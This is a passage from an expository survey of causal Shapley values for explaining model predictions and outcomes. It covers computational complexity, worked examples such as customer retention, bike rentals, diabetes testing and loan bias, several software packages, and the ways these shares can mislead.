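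The tractability results for marginal values don't apply to causal values in general, because a marginal value function leaves out the effects of features on one another. Some hardness results do apply, because marginal and causal values are equal when the features are independent and no arrows connect them. Marzouk and colleagues report that marginal values are hard to compute in this setting for neural networks and for classifiers that combine the votes of many trees, so causal values must be hard to compute for these models too.

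A similar argument applies to real outcomes. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) proves that Shapley values are #P-hard for a knapsack game, in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains a particular player and the weights of the other members stay within a limit. The paper is about ranking functions, but one can turn the game into a causal model. Let each player be an independent cause that is almost always 0 but was 1 in the case at hand, and let Y be 1 if the causes with value 1 form a coalition that scores 1. Causes outside a coalition then almost always stay at 0, so the causal scores can be made as close as one likes to the game's scores. A fast exact method for all causal Shapley values would therefore also give the Shapley values of the knapsack game.

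*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) proves that some Data Shapley values are #P-hard to compute. This result is harder to transfer to causal Shapley values because its players are training examples, which are valued by how they affect a model's predictions.

These theorems concern the worst case, so a particular model can have many classes and still be easy to compute. If the target is a weighted sum of 20 independent causes, there are more than a million classes, but each cause's share is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The method of Witter and colleagues uses only the graph, so it can't use such shortcuts in the equations. A small number of classes doesn't guarantee a fast calculation either, because evaluating even one score exactly can be hard. In practice, an analyst usually estimates each score by simulation, so the shares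 are exact only in that the averaging adds no further error.

### Asymmetric values can be easier

Asymmetric Shapley values can be easier to compute because they use fewer orders of the features. Companeetz and colleagues prove this for the version that scores coalitions by conditioning, in a setting where one root feature affects all the others and there are no other arrows. Ordinary conditional Shapley values are #P-hard to compute in this setting, even for some models that use a single feature. Asymmetric values are tractable for decision trees because the root comes first in every order, and the other features are independent once its value is known.

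Conditioning is hard in this setting because each coalition without the root gives different evidence about the root's value. Interventions avoid this problem because setting the other features doesn't change the root's distribution. For a decision tree, one can therefore also compute the symmetric causal values in reasonable time, by adding up each leaf's contribution for each possible value of the root. The advantage over conditional values here comes from the interventions and doesn't require giving up symmetry.

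For other graphs, Companeetz and colleagues group together the orders that place the same features before the one whose share they are computing. A version of Child, a standard test network, had 7.41 × 10¹¹ valid orders but an average of only about 2,003 groups per feature, and the program found all the groups in less than a second. The exact algorithm requires a tree-shaped graph, and even then the number of groups can grow exponentially. If a root has 20 direct effects, each of the other 19 can come before or after a given one, which makes 2¹⁹ groups, or about 524,000.

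When there are too many groups, one can sample valid orders, but each order must be equally likely to be drawn. Suppose A must come before B, while C can come anywhere. The valid orders are A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Choosing A or C for first place by a coin toss would produce C, A, B half the time instead of a third of the time. Companeetz and colleagues correct for this by weighting each candidate by the number of valid orders that begin with it. In the Child network, drawing 1,000 orders took about a second and gave an average relative error of around 8%, with the largest relative errors in very small shares.

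## How is the method used to explain models, and what has it shown?

An analyst can use the same formula to divide either a model's prediction or the outcome that the model predicts, but the two cases have different causal graphs.

To explain a prediction, Parafita and colleagues replace the target in the graph with the model's output. Each of the model's inputs has an arrow to the output, which has no noise term. The analyst can then score coalitions by simulation as before, using the prediction model to compute the target.

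The output's ancestors can include variables that the model never receives. For example, age can have a share of 0.1406 in a pay model that takes only education and seniority as inputs, because age affects both. The real outcome is also an ancestor of its prediction if it affects one of the inputs. Salary affects home size, so if a model uses home size to predict salary, the actual salary must stay in the graph.

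In the simulated system that Parafita and colleagues used to test their fitted models, A and B are not inputs and matter only because they lie on the path X → A → B → C. When the common cause of X and B was hidden, marginal Shapley values overrated Z and C and underrated A and B relative to the true causal Shapley values. This comparison measures how far the two definitions differ, not which one is more useful to a user.

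To explain the outcome itself, the analyst needs a causal model of the process that produced it, including an equation for the outcome. A model that predicts an unconfounded outcome from its direct causes can supply this equation. But most prediction models have other inputs, because their builders choose whichever inputs improve accuracy.

### Why customers renew

The customer-retention example that Jung and colleagues discuss comes from a simulation in which every effect is known. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, to predict who would renew a subscription. The model received eight features, but not how much customers need the product or how many bugs they encounter, both of which also affect renewal.

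Discounts, advertising spending and reported bugs had the highest SHAP importance. Customers who reported more bugs had higher predicted chances of renewal, because customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. Customers with larger discounts had lower predicted chances, because the sales staff offer larger discounts to those who seem less interested. Both patterns are real and useful for prediction.

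The equations of the simulation give very different answers about what would happen if the company changed something. For a customer with a 50% chance of renewing, the direct effects are:

| Change | New chance of renewal |
|---|---|
| One more unit of product need (about one standard deviation) | 78% |
| A discount larger by 10 percentage points | 50.9% |
| One more bug encountered | 49.6% |
| One more bug reported | 50% |
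| More advertising aimed at the customer | 50% |

Reported bugs and advertising do not cause renewal, directly or indirectly, so their causal Shapley values for renewal are zero. But they are inputs to the model, so they can have large causal Shapley values for the predicted renewal. A manager who replaced marginal Shapley values with causal ones could therefore still conclude that advertising keeps customers, unless the manager also changed the target from predicted renewal to actual renewal.

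Changing the target makes the calculation harder. Product need affects both discounts and renewal, so the data do not determine a discount's effect unless the company records product need. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by listing product need among the recorded features. The effect of advertising is easier to check, because the company records both causes of advertising, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade. Dillon and colleagues adjusted for possible confounders with double machine learning and correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal.

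### Two days at 13 °C

Heskes and colleagues first demonstrated the method in 2020 on daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost on 80% of the days, using seven features:

- the number of days since January 2011, which captures the growth of the service
- two variables that follow the calendar as a cosine and a sine wave and together represent the season
- temperature, "feels like" temperature, wind speed and humidity

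Besides the assumptions about season and weather already described, they placed the day count first in the causal order and treated the two seasonal variables as confounded.

The main example compares 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13 °C on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both the temperature and the predicted rentals were low for October but high for December. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. Asymmetric values mainly emphasized the season. Causal values credited both season and temperature, and their explanations differed between the two days.

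A simplified model makes the pattern easier to follow. Suppose each extra degree adds 100 predicted rentals, and the temperature averages 15 °C over the year, 17 °C in October and 5 °C in December. At exactly 13 °C, the prediction is 200 below the mean in either month. The shares are:

| Kind of value | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
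| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | 100 | −300 | −500 | 300 |
| Asymmetric | 200 | −400 | −1,000 | 800 |

Only the causal and asymmetric values give the temperature a positive share in December, when 13 °C is mild for the time of year.

*shapr* repeats the study on 146 test days. Season again often has larger asymmetric shares than temperature. Temperature's asymmetric shares are close to zero, perhaps because most days are about as warm as expected for the season. The comparison includes marginal, conditional and two kinds of asymmetric values, but not the symmetric causal values that Heskes and colleagues recommend. It therefore supports their findings about the alternatives but does not test their main result.

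Nobody knows the correct shares for these two days. Heskes and colleagues preferred the causal values because they give a sensible explanation that takes both features into account. Their causal model is only approximate. The day count determines the date, and therefore the season, exactly, but the normal distribution they fitted can represent only a loose linear link. They also treated the two seasonal variables as confounded, so setting one does not constrain the other, and some simulated days combine values that match no calendar date.

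### Explaining the data directly

Parafita and colleagues applied the method to two real data sets, with no separate prediction model to explain. For each, they drew a causal graph, fitted a deep causal graph to the data, and ranked the causes by the average absolute value of their shares.

The first data set comes from 2015 and combines health statistics with a lifestyle survey. About 14% of the people in it have diabetes. Parafita and colleagues selected ten of the 21 features and drew the graph using common sense, with six of the ten as ancestors of diabetes. Across 1,000 people, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and body mass index had the largest shares, while physical activity and eating fruit and vegetables had smaller shares. The share of body mass index became positive at a value of about 30, the usual threshold for obesity. Higher values raised the chance of diabetes by up to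 20 percentage points, and lower values reduced it by up to 10.

The other four features, including smoking, had shares of zero because they were not ancestors in the graph. These zeros are assumptions, so smoking's share would be zero even if smoking were a strong cause of diabetes. Parafita and colleagues present the study as an illustration and warn against relying on its medical conclusions.

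The second data set covers the same bicycle service as the study by Heskes and colleagues, but by the hour. The hour of the day had the largest average share, followed by the noise term and then temperature. The hour raised rentals between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. and lowered them at night. Temperature mainly lowered rentals below 15 °C and above 35 °C, while humidity mattered only above 80% and wind only above 15 km/h.

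The noise term probably ranks high partly because rentals grew over the two years and this graph has no variable for the date, so the growth ends up in the noise. The other patterns are plausible, but they are weak evidence that the causal calculation adds anything, because a simple plot of average rentals by hour or temperature might show much the same. The two bicycle studies also can't confirm each other, since one explains a model's daily predictions and the other explains actual hourly rentals.

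### Which features make a model accurate?

Averaging the sizes of many individual shares shows which features move predictions, but not whether they make the predictions better. Breuer, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *CAGE*, use a different value function to measure each feature's contribution to a model's accuracy across a whole data set:

v(S) = −E[ loss( E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], Y ) ]

For each case, the inner expectation is the mean prediction when an intervention sets only the features in S. The loss measures how far this prediction is from the actual outcome, and the outer expectation averages the loss over all cases. Shapley's formula then divides the total reduction in loss among the features. CAGE is a causal version of SAGE, an earlier method that does not account for causal links between features.

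In the chain A → B → Y, suppose the model is f = 3B, the loss is squared error, and A and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The average loss is 46 with no feature set, 10 with A set, and 1 with B or both set. A reduces the loss by 36 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its importance is the average of the two, 18. B's importance is 27, and together they account for the full reduction of 45. If the features outside each coalition were drawn independently, A would get 0 and B would get 45.

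CAGE compares predictions under intervention with outcomes that occurred without one, which can produce odd results. In the retention example, larger discounts slightly raise the chance of renewal, but the customers who received them renewed less often. Even a model that had learned the correct effect would make worse predictions given only the discount than given no features, so the discount's contribution would be negative whenever it came first in the ordering.

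Breuer and colleagues prove that CAGE satisfies versions of Jung and colleagues' four axioms. But they state the axiom of causal irrelevance for features that do not affect the outcome, while their proof requires that the feature does not affect the prediction. For example, reported bugs do not affect renewal, but they could have a non-zero CAGE value because the model uses them.

Breuer and colleagues tested CAGE on three simulated data sets with known equations. In one, two features completely determined a third, which had the largest coefficient in the equation for the outcome. For a linear model, SAGE ranked this third feature first and CAGE ranked it last. They consider the CAGE ranking correct because the other two features fully explain the third, and they write that such a feature gets no importance in general.

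The definition does not support this conclusion. If B always equals 2A in the chain, setting either variable reduces the loss from 37 to 1, so each should have an importance of 18. The low value in the experiment may therefore come from the fitted model, the particular equations or the sampling. Breuer and colleagues could have used the known equations to compute exact CAGE values for comparison, but they judged the results against their own expectations.

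Breuer and colleagues also tried CAGE on 1,500 records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. A neural network predicted the disease from seven features with 85% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did so with 88%. CAGE and SAGE gave similar results, although two biomarkers late in the causal order lost somewhat more importance than other features under CAGE. Breuer and colleagues suggest that the results were similar because complex models learn only correlations and lose the causal information. This is doubtful, because CAGE introduces the causal links when it simulates the features, whatever the model has learned. A simpler possible explanation is that the assumed graph puts six of the seven features into two confounded groups, and setting one feature in such a group does not change the others.

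### Causal SHAP

Causal SHAP, the method by Ng and colleagues, changes the original definition by reweighting and rescaling the causal Shapley values. The rescaled values can violate SHAP's consistency property, although Ng and colleagues say the values preserve it. Consistency means that a feature's share cannot fall if its marginal contributions stay the same or grow. Suppose two features have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and each adds 1 to every coalition. After rescaling, their shares are 1.8 and 0.2. If the second feature now adds nothing, the first feature's share falls to 1, although its own contributions have not changed.

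The weights also mix the method's two uses, because they measure effects on the real outcome while the shares divide a model's prediction. In one test, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also led people to drink more coffee, which had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a share of exactly zero, but KernelSHAP gave it about 1.95, so the model evidently used coffee as a predictor. The zero correctly describes the causes of cancer but not the model's behaviour. An ordinary causal Shapley value for the prediction would generally give coffee some credit, because the model takes coffee as an input.

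Ng and colleagues compared the shares of smoking and stress with a "ground truth":

| Method | Smoking | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| "Ground truth" | 5.22 | 0.25 |
| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | 3.95 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 5.94 | 1.91 |

Causal SHAP comes closest to the benchmark, but the benchmark consists of ordinary SHAP values computed after removing coffee from the features, so a method scores well by agreeing with SHAP on a different set of inputs. In a second simulation, body mass index was the only direct cause of cardiovascular risk, and Ng and colleagues left it out of the comparison because its ground truth was hard to interpret.

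Causal SHAP was also tested on two medical data sets, on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, where the true shares are unknown. The test added features to a random forest's input in each method's order of importance and measured how well the forest's predictions separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on the first data set and 0.6271 on the second, against 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best rival methods. Scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these leads are weak evidence that Causal SHAP is better. The test also measures how much the top-ranked features help prediction, and a feature can help without being a cause.

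### Software

Heskes and colleagues wrote the first implementation, CauSHAPley, by adapting an early version of the R package shapr. CauSHAPley assumes normally distributed features. Another R package, shapFlex, partly implements asymmetric values, but the paper *shapr* describes it as experimental and unmaintained for five years.

Version 1.0.8 of the shapr package, which *shapr* describes, has causal Shapley values built in. It computes conditional values if the causal settings are left at their defaults, and marginal values if the user declares all features confounded and gives no causal order. The players can be single features or groups of features. If they are groups, the causal order must refer to the same groups.

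The program draws the missing features one group at a time, which can take a long time with some methods, such as those based on decision trees. *shapr* therefore recommends the normal distribution or a related method when one of these suits the data, and otherwise a neural network that learns all the required distributions together. The Python version, shaprpy, runs the R package in the background, so users must install both. It does not yet support parallel computation, and its developers consider it less mature than the R package.

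The package explains predictions by dividing them among the model's inputs, so it would not report a share for age for the pay model that doesn't receive age. It also doesn't fit a causal model of a real outcome, but Parafita and colleagues published code for that with their experiments.

### Applications and users

A presentation by Bucur (2025) mentions health applications, including studies of socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the United States, deaths among dialysis patients, and cancer diagnosis. The cancer researchers propose causal explanations because predictive models are vulnerable to biases and spurious correlations. Bucur also describes two extensions. Watson's "rational Shapley values" change the reference distribution to explain why one outcome occurred rather than another. Wang, Zhang and Fu learn a complete causal graph with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that can determine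 which way the arrows point in a linear model if the noise is not normally distributed.

None of the experiments described above tested whether explanations helped the people who received them. Heskes and colleagues appeal to psychological theories, as do Breuer and colleagues, who use them to argue that giving importance to root causes is natural. These theories concern how people explain events, not whether a list of numerical shares would help a doctor or a manager. Heskes and colleagues cite research on how data scientists use interpretability tools, and warn that people often trust such tools too much and apply them without understanding their limits. A useful study would therefore have to test whether users draw correct conclusions from the shares, as well as whether they find them intuitive.

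## When do the values mislead?

Users can draw wrong conclusions from the shares even when the graph is right and the coalition scores are exact. The risk is greatest when the target causes the features, as a disease causes test results.

Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe give an example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. The glucose reading G follows the equation

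G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. In this simulation 15% of patients have diabetes, C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

If the target is the disease, breakfast and glucose both have a causal Shapley value of zero, because neither causes diabetes. These values are correct but of little use to the doctor, who relies on glucose to detect the disease.

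If the target is instead a model's prediction of diabetes from C and G, both features are causes of the prediction. The best possible model gives the probability of diabetes as

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 · (G − 0.4C − 109.3)))

It subtracts the part of the reading that comes from breakfast. For two patients with a reading of 130, the scores and shares are:

| | Small breakfast (C = 35) | Large breakfast (C = 85) |
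|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing set | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Score with breakfast set | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Score with glucose set | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Score with both set | 0.935 | 0.005 |
| Breakfast's share | 0.277 | −0.188 |
| Glucose's share | 0.508 | 0.042 |

The large breakfast seems to lower the risk of diabetes by almost 19 percentage points. Martin and Haufe found the same pattern across their simulated patients and call it false. A larger breakfast doesn't lower the risk of diabetes, but the model does lower its estimate of that risk for a given reading when the breakfast was larger.

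Setting only breakfast leaves the mean prediction at 0.150, because a larger breakfast also raises glucose and the model corrects for that rise exactly. The negative share therefore doesn't mean that eating more would lower the prediction.

### Collider bias and a remedy

Glucose is a collider, a variable with arrows pointing into it from two others. Conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes even if they are independent. Among patients with a reading of 130, 93% of those who ate the small breakfast have diabetes, compared with 0.5% of those who ate the large one, because the large breakfast already explains the high reading.

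This association is called collider bias. Conditional Shapley values contain it because they condition on glucose. Causal Shapley values for the prediction contain it too, because the model has learned to use the association, and intervening on the inputs doesn't change how the model computes the prediction from them.

Martin and Haufe propose a different measure, which they call the cc-Shapley value, for "causal context". It intervenes on the features that form the context but only observes the feature under study. The contribution of Xᵢ to a coalition S becomes

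E[Y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, do(S = s)] − E[Y | do(S = s)]

and Shapley's weights average these contributions as usual. The target is the disease itself. Setting glucose cuts it off from both its causes, so breakfast then carries no information about diabetes and its share is zero. Observing a reading of 130 raises the probability of diabetes from 0.150 to 0.177 on its own, and to 0.935 if the breakfast was small. Glucose's share for that patient is therefore the average of 0.027 and 0.785, or 0.406.

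Studying each feature alone would also avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that matter only in combination, such as the two inputs of XOR.

With this remedy, the shares no longer add up to the deviation. For the patient with the small breakfast, the deviation is 0.785, but her shares are 0 and 0.406. A non-zero share also no longer identifies a cause, since glucose gets one without causing the disease. The cc-Shapley value measures how informative a feature is, which is different from what the causal Shapley value measures.

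In a second simulation, a high body mass index raises the chance of diabetes, and both affect two measures of blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, while cc-Shapley values correctly linked it to a higher risk. A causal Shapley value for the disease itself would have given body mass index the same share as cc-Shapley, because it is the only feature that causes the disease and nothing confounds the two. Causal Shapley and cc-Shapley values differ only for the blood-sugar measures, whose causal Shapley values are zero.

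Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and learned their causal graphs with DirectLiNGAM. They compared one feature's regression coefficient with and without a second feature as context. When the second feature acted almost only as a collider, conditioning on it usually changed the coefficient considerably, but intervening on it did not. This confirms the theory and suggests that the learned graphs were accurate enough. However, the noise was non-normal, as DirectLiNGAM requires, and the test covered a single context rather than whole cc-Shapley values.

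A test on real data used measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph. The target was the level of the protein PKA. Two other proteins, PKC and P38, are connected to PKA through colliders. When PKC is considered alone, a high level of it goes with a slightly higher level of PKA. Conditional Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or even negative association, while cc-Shapley values kept the positive one. Nobody knows the correct shares for these proteins, so the result shows that the choice of method matters in a realistic system, but not that the cc-Shapley values are right.

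### What a share of zero means

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) examines what a score of zero means under many measures of importance. For causal Shapley values, its guarantee is the null-player property, which requires that setting the variable never changes the score of any coalition. However, the paper's formula mentions only setting the variable by itself. That condition is not enough, because setting breakfast by itself never changes the mean prediction, yet breakfast's share can be −0.188.

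A variable that does change some of the scores can also have a share of zero, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a trial gives medicine A to a random half of the patients and, independently, medicine B to a random half. The recovery rates are:

| | Without A | With A |
|---|---|---|
| Without B | 20% | 50% |
| With B | 60% | 50% |

The mean recovery rate is 45%. For a patient who took both medicines, setting A first raises the expected rate to 50%, a gain of 5 points. Setting B first raises it to 55%, and adding A then lowers it to 50%, a loss of 5 points. A's share is the average of these two changes, which is zero, and B's share is 5 points. A share of zero doesn't mean that A made no difference to this patient, because the recovery rate is 60% for patients who take B alone and 50% for those who take both.

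Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out cancellation. They also know of no evidence on how often it happens, and they don't claim that it is common.

Checking other cases can help. A's share is 10 points for a patient who took only A. If the causes are independent and nothing confounds the outcome, as in this trial, a cause whose share is zero in every possible case has no effect on the mean outcome. The check can fail if one cause affects another. In the earlier example where A raised Y through B and lowered it directly by half as much, A's share was zero whatever values A and B took.

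A cause can also affect the outcome without affecting its mean. If Y = A × noise and the noise has mean zero, A determines how widely Y varies, but A's share is always zero.

A variable with a zero share can still be informative, as glucose is when the disease is the target. A variable with a large share may also add nothing to a prediction. In the chain A → B → Y, A's share is 3, but someone who already knows B can't predict Y any better by learning A.

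These distinctions matter in fairness audits. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute, whereas a causal criterion concerns whether setting the attribute would change the predictions. Suppose the region where people live influences both their religion and their income, and a lender's model uses only income. Religion may then have a causal share of zero even though the model approves members of one religion far more often.

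### Equal shares for a cause and its mediator

Urbaniak and colleagues base their objection on a chain, X → M → Y, in which every variable is 1 and has a mean of 0.5. X and M each receive a causal Shapley value of 0.25, although only M affects Y directly. This is because setting either one first raises the expected value of Y by 0.5, and setting the other afterwards adds nothing.

The tie is partly a coincidence of the numbers. M equaled X, so M's noise term was zero and M added nothing to the value it got from X. If M had been 1.2, X's share would still have been 0.25, but M's would have been 0.45. Even when the shares are equal, the decomposition by Heskes and colleagues separates the two roles, since X's share is entirely indirect and M's is entirely direct.

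The alternative measure that Urbaniak and colleagues propose ranks M above X by only 0.034 in its simplest version, a margin they call fragile. They can widen it to 0.133 by adding "witnesses", variables that stay at their actual values while the candidate causes change. But they use M as the witness when scoring X and vice versa, so they describe the comparison as only illustrative.

Their example of a biased bank is harder to answer. The bank checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. The chances of getting a loan are:

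| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0% | 18% |
| Man | 4.5% | 90% |

Half the applicants are women, and half of each sex have good credit. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Her causal Shapley values for the rejection are 0.107 for gender and 0.174 for credit, so credit has the higher value even though the bank probably never looked at it. The alternative measure gives 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit if the result of the credit check can serve as a witness. Without that witness, credit again has the higher value.

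Credit does deserve the larger share of Alice's expected chance of rejection. Good credit would have raised a woman's chance of a loan from 0% to 18%, while being a man with bad credit would have raised it only to 4.5%. But Alice may want to know why the bank rejected her. Suppose an analyst learns from the bank's records that it didn't check her credit, and adds the missing check as a third player. The shares become about 0.113 for the missing check, 0.101 for credit and 0.068 for gender. Credit still ranks above gender, although it can't have influenced a decision made without looking at it. The objection therefore succeeds for questions of blame in a single case, much as in the flu shot example.

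### Combinations that could hardly occur

Bob, a man with bad credit, failed the check. If the check result is a player, one coalition sets it to "failed" and leaves credit free, so half of the simulated applicants have good credit and a failed check. No applicant can have both, because only people with bad credit fail. Urbaniak and colleagues' target is the average outcome in the data for each combination of gender, credit and check result. There is no average for applicants with good credit and a failed check, so all of Bob's causal Shapley values are undefined.

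The problem comes partly from that choice of target. Their own measure can use the same combination because, under the causal model's equations, a man in that position has a 5% chance of a loan. A causal Shapley value for the bank's actual decision could use the same equations.

Interventions are meant to break the usual links between variables, so an unusual combination is not in itself an error. A firm can promote someone without a degree even if it has never done so. The coalition then has a clear meaning, but there are no data from which to estimate its score. When no action could produce the combination, the coalition's meaning is also unclear. For example, nobody can set a person's body mass index while leaving height and weight free, because the index is calculated from them.

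Two models can make the same predictions for every possible case and still give different causal shares. In a data set that Kumar and colleagues describe, X₃ is always the product of X₁ and X₂. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent with mean zero, and the observed values are 2, 3 and 6. The causal shares of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1, 1 and 4 for the model f = X₃, and 3, 3 and 0 for the model f = X₁X₂. The models' scores differ only for the three coalitions that set X₃ without setting both X₁ and X₂, and these are exactly the coalitions that produce impossible inputs.

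This difference may interest someone explaining how the program works, but an analyst explaining what happened in the world can avoid it by treating the three features as a single player, which receives 6 under either model.

### What a single share leaves out

Two causes can each receive a share of 3 in very different situations:

| Situation | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ | Score of both | Shares |
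|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own effect | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| They work only together | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Either is enough | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 |

Removing one cause would halve the effect in the first situation, eliminate it in the second and change nothing in the third. A user can't tell from the shares alone which situation applies.

Kumar and colleagues show that features with very different values can also receive equal shares. If a model multiplies d independent features with mean zero, every feature receives 1/d of the prediction. For two features with values of 0.1 and 60, the prediction is 6 and each feature receives 3. Causal Shapley values give the same equal split if the features don't affect one another.

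Witter and colleagues suggest reporting interactions as well. For a pair of causes i and j, the Shapley interaction index averages

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over the coalitions S of the other causes. In the table's three situations the index is 0, 6 and −6, so it distinguishes them. In the medicine trial it is −10 points, which warns the doctor that A's share of zero is not the whole story.

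An extension called n-Shapley values combines such interactions with the individual shares so that they still add up to the total. If it includes only pairs, it subtracts half of each interaction from each of the two members' shares. In the trial, this gives A 5 points, B 10, and their interaction −10, which still add up to 5.

Interactions only partly solve the problem. Twenty causes have 190 pairs, and including larger groups brings the total to more than a million terms, as many as there are coalitions to summarise. A negative interaction can also mean that two causes interfere with each other, as two medicines may, or that one acts through the other. In the chain A → B → Y, for example, the interaction is −6 even though Y depends directly only on B.

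Even with a single cause, the share doesn't show how changing that cause further would affect the outcome. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The mean score is 0, so a person with x = 1 scores 2 and x receives a share of 2. This is the maximum score, so raising x further would lower it, even though x is above average and its share is positive.
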